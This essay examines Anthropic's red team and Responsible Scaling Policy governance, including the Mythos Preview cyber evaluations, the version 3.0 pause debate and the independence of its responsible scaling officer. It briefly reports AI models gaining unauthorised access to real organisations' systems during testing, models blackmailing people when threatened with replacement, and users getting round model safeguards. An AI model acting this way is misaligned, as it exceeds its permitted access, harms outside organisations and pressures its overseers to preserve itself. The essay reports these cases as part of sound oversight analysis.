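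Instead, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic wanted defenders to use the model first, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. The programme now has three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns hacking, and in 2025 the company was unsure whether cyberattacks could be catastrophic enough to qualify. Executives therefore appear to have restricted Mythos Preview because of the team's evidence, although no rule required it. This suggests that the team has influence, but a voluntary restriction is also easier to drop than a required one.

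Outside tests supported the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model a step up over its predecessors, particularly in multi-stage simulated attacks. About a month later, a newer version completed one of the institute's two practice networks in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

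In July 2026, after reviewing its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

The team's page now begins with cyber defence. Anthropic lists a service that searches open-source software for flaws at the maintainers' request, work on proving mathematically that programs behave as intended, and a study of how advanced hacking ability is spreading to other developers' models.

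### Graham's case for common standards

Graham describes himself as "AGI-pilled", meaning he is convinced that AI models will keep getting better. He doesn't think anyone else has AI's risks under control. He told TIME that people who grew up in a peaceful world imagine a room full of adults somewhere who know how to fix things, but that no such room exists. He is nonetheless optimistic about where AI could lead if developers avoid the pitfalls.

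On 23 July 2026, Graham argued on television that the whole industry should work with government to decide how to test models, and should publish the results before release, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*. The presenter, Maria Bartiromo, brought up an experiment in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. Graham called it a good indicator of abilities that are only now becoming real. He warned that behaviour first seen in research may later appear in ordinary use, so companies that deploy AI agents need to monitor them too. He called Glasswing a major success, though he is not a disinterested judge of it, and praised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for helping to coordinate repairs.

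### Testing and advocacy

Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives, and that putting this one under policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer, made a similar point more approvingly, saying that companies known for safety help write the rules and get the most sensitive contracts. Clark expects the team's work to lead to a far larger market for AI, but he maintains that safety is the main purpose.

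It is hard to guess which way this would bias the results, because frightening findings help a company that wants regulation and may also advertise a powerful product, while reassuring ones help a company that wants to launch soon. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Amodei of using fear to win rules that would hurt competitors, which Amodei called "an outrageous lie". In the February 2025 trial, the temptation was to report reassuring findings.

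A better test of the team's honesty is whether outsiders get the same results. They did for Mythos Preview, but in other cases they often can't check. Anthropic keeps some of its biological limits and results secret, for good reason, and shares them only with its testing partners. Clark told Goldman that the company's forecast to the White House, of very powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027, came directly from the team's new tests. He trusts those tests because they are unpublished, so no model can have trained on the answers. But that also meant the White House couldn't judge the tests independently, and in 2025 officials had to take the forecast largely on trust. It has held up well since.

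Anthropic recognized the difficulty in its 2023 report, which called for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security tests. For the team to meet its stated aim of giving decision-makers evidence, someone else must be able to check the data. The team itself doesn't have to be neutral, just as a drug company doesn't have to be neutral to run a trial.

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, proposed a different test in 2025: whether Anthropic would put its business second when its own policy team raised a legitimate national security concern. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back from general release is fairly good but incomplete evidence that it would, since the company also gained publicity and close ties with some of the world's largest firms.

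In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive told Bessent that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government then imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take both models offline. Officials accused the company of releasing them despite knowing the risk, and Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Graham was one of three technical staff due to meet the Commerce Department the following Monday, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

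He was an obvious person to send because he knew the tests, but he also represented a company that wanted its products back. Three months earlier, the reorganisation had given advocacy to a different team. The officials did at least have their own experts, from the National Security Agency and several other parts of government, in the technical discussions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), and the administration later lifted the restrictions.

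## Holden Karnofsky's hiring and the dispute over independence

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the RSP. Anthropic did not announce the hire, which Fortune reported in February after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile (Mathews and Goldman, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, 2025). An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that he was a member of the technical staff and reported to Jared Kaplan, the RSO. The company did not describe him as Head of Responsible Scaling, a post it had advertised three months earlier, though some of his work overlapped with that role.

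Karnofsky knew the subject well. He had co-founded and run Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies. He later wrote about voluntary safety commitments while at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*.

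### What he worked on

Karnofsky gives the fullest account of his job in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal essay he published on the day version 3.0 came out. He began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after the company adopted it. Once on staff, he advised teams on how to meet the ASL-3 standard.

To make Claude hard to jailbreak, Anthropic had to invent good classifiers, and engineers had to build them into the production systems and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decided who deserved an exemption. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. The people involved had different managers and other priorities, so the RSO met regularly with many departments, and Karnofsky answered their questions about what the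 policy required.

He also worked on the public report that justified the ASL-3 safeguards. He found that the report discouraged people from weakening the safeguards, because colleagues would point out that its next update would have to explain the change.

### Karnofsky's argument for version 3.0

Karnofsky started pushing for a new policy in February 2025, a month after he joined, and led the work on it. He takes significant responsibility for dropping the promise to pause. He wanted such policies to make companies build safeguards quickly, to test practices that governments could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. In his view, a unilateral pause was never their main purpose. METR's original proposal even suggested that a company might continue if less careful rivals raced ahead, as long as it admitted that its work was no longer safe.

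Karnofsky argues that a public goal is most useful when it is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was such a goal, and he believes Anthropic would not have got as far on it without the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led staff to concentrate on a few measures against theft of the model's weights, such as limits on how much data can leave the network. He worries that they neglected duller improvements that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack.

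People understood the higher safety levels to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this in its announcement of version 3.0 because it would have undermined the point of the policy.

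Karnofsky also thought the promise made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which would badly hurt the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were still below those thresholds. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

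His remaining argument is about what a pause would achieve. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic says laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in. Karnofsky expects AI companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone". If one of them paused there, he thinks, it would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He believes some companies near the frontier would welcome another's pause as an opportunity, so he does not see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which rivals would all be better off if they could agree to hold back.

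Version 3.0 relies on its public roadmap, rather than the promise, to push staff to improve the safeguards. Karnofsky compares the roadmap to trying to beat his personal best in a 5-kilometre race, which he says makes him run faster than trying to break the world record.

Some firmer commitments remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead. It also promises to match its rivals' overall safety, delaying its own models until it catches up, if it has strong evidence that all those with comparably powerful models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. Karnofsky regards these clauses mainly as a signal of intentions, since Anthropic can rarely know how careful its competitors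 are.

Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold fits his argument about honesty. By then, meeting the threshold no longer committed Anthropic to a pause, so the declaration was easier to make but also required much less of the company. Nobody can know whether it would have made the same declaration under the old rules.

### The case against version 3.0

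A commenter on Karnofsky's essay wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. By this account, employees had told the commenter to hold Anthropic to its thresholds, and some had dismissed warnings that it could never secure its models against states. The commenter considers the change a broken promise, although the written policy always allowed revisions. The commenter exempts Karnofsky from this criticism, calling his statements clear and consistent over the years. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

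Others worried about the effect on the industry. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the new policy at first but came to support it cautiously. They think that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have attracted far more attention than publishing a worrying report. They also point out that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not keep up, but now promises weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies, and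 some might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

In the end, Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. If Anthropic had retained the promise and relied on the old escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also valued the new reports, particularly those on models that Anthropic uses only internally.

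But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability, or guarantee a minimum budget or staff size for its safety goals, but Version 3.4 includes neither measure.

Karnofsky's point about pressure also applies here. If the people who assess a model have strong reasons to call it safe, a company can reduce the consequences of an honest answer, as version 3.0 did, or give the decision to people with less at stake. Anthropic has made much less progress on the second approach.

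### Founders, relatives and shareholders

Both people known to have served as RSO, Sam McCandlish and Kaplan, were co-founders and senior technical executives, so each helped lead development of the models the policy was meant to keep safe.

They also hold large stakes in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, lists their holdings at the end of September 2026. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The values below use that price and do not account for any shares the founders sold in the offering or the cost of exercising their options.

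| Person | Part in the policy | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | RSO since October 2024 | 242.4 million | $20.1 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | Chairs the board | 241.4 million | $20.0 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Approves Risk Reports with the RSO | 240.6 million | $20.0 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | RSO until October 2024 | 231.8 million | $19.2 billion |

At that price, a 1% fall in the shares costs Kaplan about $200 million on paper. Daniela Amodei's total includes about 264,500 options and stock units, worth at most $22 million, that belong to her husband, Karnofsky. Nearly all of his financial interest in Anthropic therefore comes through his marriage. He has publicly disclosed that interest. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which makes personal greed a less likely motive, but people who want to fund good causes also have a reason to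 want a higher share price.

Mathews and Goldman report that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario while they were engaged. When Karnofsky finished version 3.0, his brother-in-law and his manager had to propose it, and a board that included his wife had to approve it after consulting the Trust. The policy does not require directors to step aside in such a case, though other company rules may.

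The RSO doesn't report to the board independently either. Kaplan reports his decisions jointly with the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Kaplan and the other six founders also share control of the votes that elect the directors the Trust doesn't choose, so he has a say in who oversees him.

None of this proves that money or family has changed a decision. There are also good reasons to give the job to a founder. The work on jailbreaks depended on busy people in many departments, and a junior compliance officer would have struggled to get their attention. Kaplan understands how models improve with scale, so staff can't easily mislead him with a weak technical argument. Colleagues may be more willing to accept a costly delay from someone who helped build the company.

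A founder is also harder to dismiss. A risk officer hired from outside would probably be paid partly in shares and could lose the job after an unpopular decision. Kaplan has far more money at stake but much less reason to fear losing his job.

These are strong arguments for having a founder carry out the policy, but weaker ones for having the same person approve the results. A person needs authority over engineers to get classifiers into every product, but not to judge whether a Risk Report is convincing. Anthropic could have Kaplan keep carrying out the policy and have someone who does not develop models approve the results.

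### How other rules separate these jobs

Large companies in other industries often divide risk management this way. Under the Three Lines Model, a standard scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the managers who run a business also manage its risks. Risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board, independently of management. Jonas Schuett, who researches AI governance, has argued since 2023 that leading AI developers need such auditors, who could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and receive complaints from whistleblowers.

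The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic signed in 2025, contains a similar idea. Under the code, companies should divide responsibility for serious risks between oversight, management, monitoring and assurance. One accepted way to do this is to assign monitoring to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development. A chief science officer would not fit that description. However, companies may meet the requirement in other ways, and Anthropic handles its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it may have given this role to somebody else. GovAI finds that Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match the safety reports expected under the code.

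Anthropic is stricter about outsiders who review its Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of the policy, they must have experience of testing for dangerous abilities and good reasons to be candid. Anthropic says a firm whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it would not qualify. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works at Anthropic.

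The standard is so high that neither Karnofsky nor Kaplan would qualify as a reviewer. Karnofsky's reason is that many Anthropic employees have friends in the small world of AI safety, and employees' donations could become a major source of income for the charities best able to do the reviews. He also expects the public to trust outside reviewers partly because of "their lack of the problematic incentives we have".

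The policy has no comparable rule for the RSO. Anthropic could require the RSO to have no role in developing models, or let the officer report to the Trust without the chief executive's involvement. It could also keep relatives of the top executives out of votes on the policy. A complete ban on financial interests would be impractical, because it would exclude almost any employee who receives shares.

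### New checks and the arguments of 2026

Anthropic has mostly added people who can check the officer's work rather than changing who holds the post. Most importantly, since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The review can cover all or part of the report and can be public or private. In a full public review, reviewers approved by the Trust assess the evidence, state where they disagree and judge whether Anthropic redacted too much. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise criticise the report and how Anthropic treated them.

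The Trust must know when to ask, though. In his analysis of the prospectus, Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Its members depend on the company's briefings, which won't cover a problem the company has overlooked, such as the contractors' missing filters.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Dario Amodei's proposed principles for AI laws include "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept such evaluators even if its rivals don't. This would be a bigger change than another review of a finished report, because the evaluators could see things that the report's authors had left out or never known.

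Some critics doubt that any arrangement inside a company is enough. In September 2026 Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His objection would also apply to a new RSO with no shares and no relatives at the company, since Anthropic would still choose its own supervisor.

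A month later the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them with Amodei's reply. In the two about internal checks, Calvin objected that version 3.0 had abandoned the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that the Frontier Compliance Framework contained no binding rules on models used only inside the company. Other criticisms concerned Anthropic's huge purchases of computing power, its spending on automated AI research and a draft law that would have overridden parts of state law.

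In a long reply, Amodei defended version 3.0 and the compliance framework, saying the company needed flexibility, and described the spending on computing and research as ordinary business. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three matters better, including the draft law and a letter to Congress about Claude's unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. He took responsibility for them and wrote that a company of Anthropic's size ought to face harsh criticism almost every day.

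He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. It had also supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular and put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

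The list is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. It is weaker evidence that they don't need independent supervision, because the chief executive chose the examples and the same small group made most of the decisions. An independent officer would be most useful when that group is wrong without realizing it.
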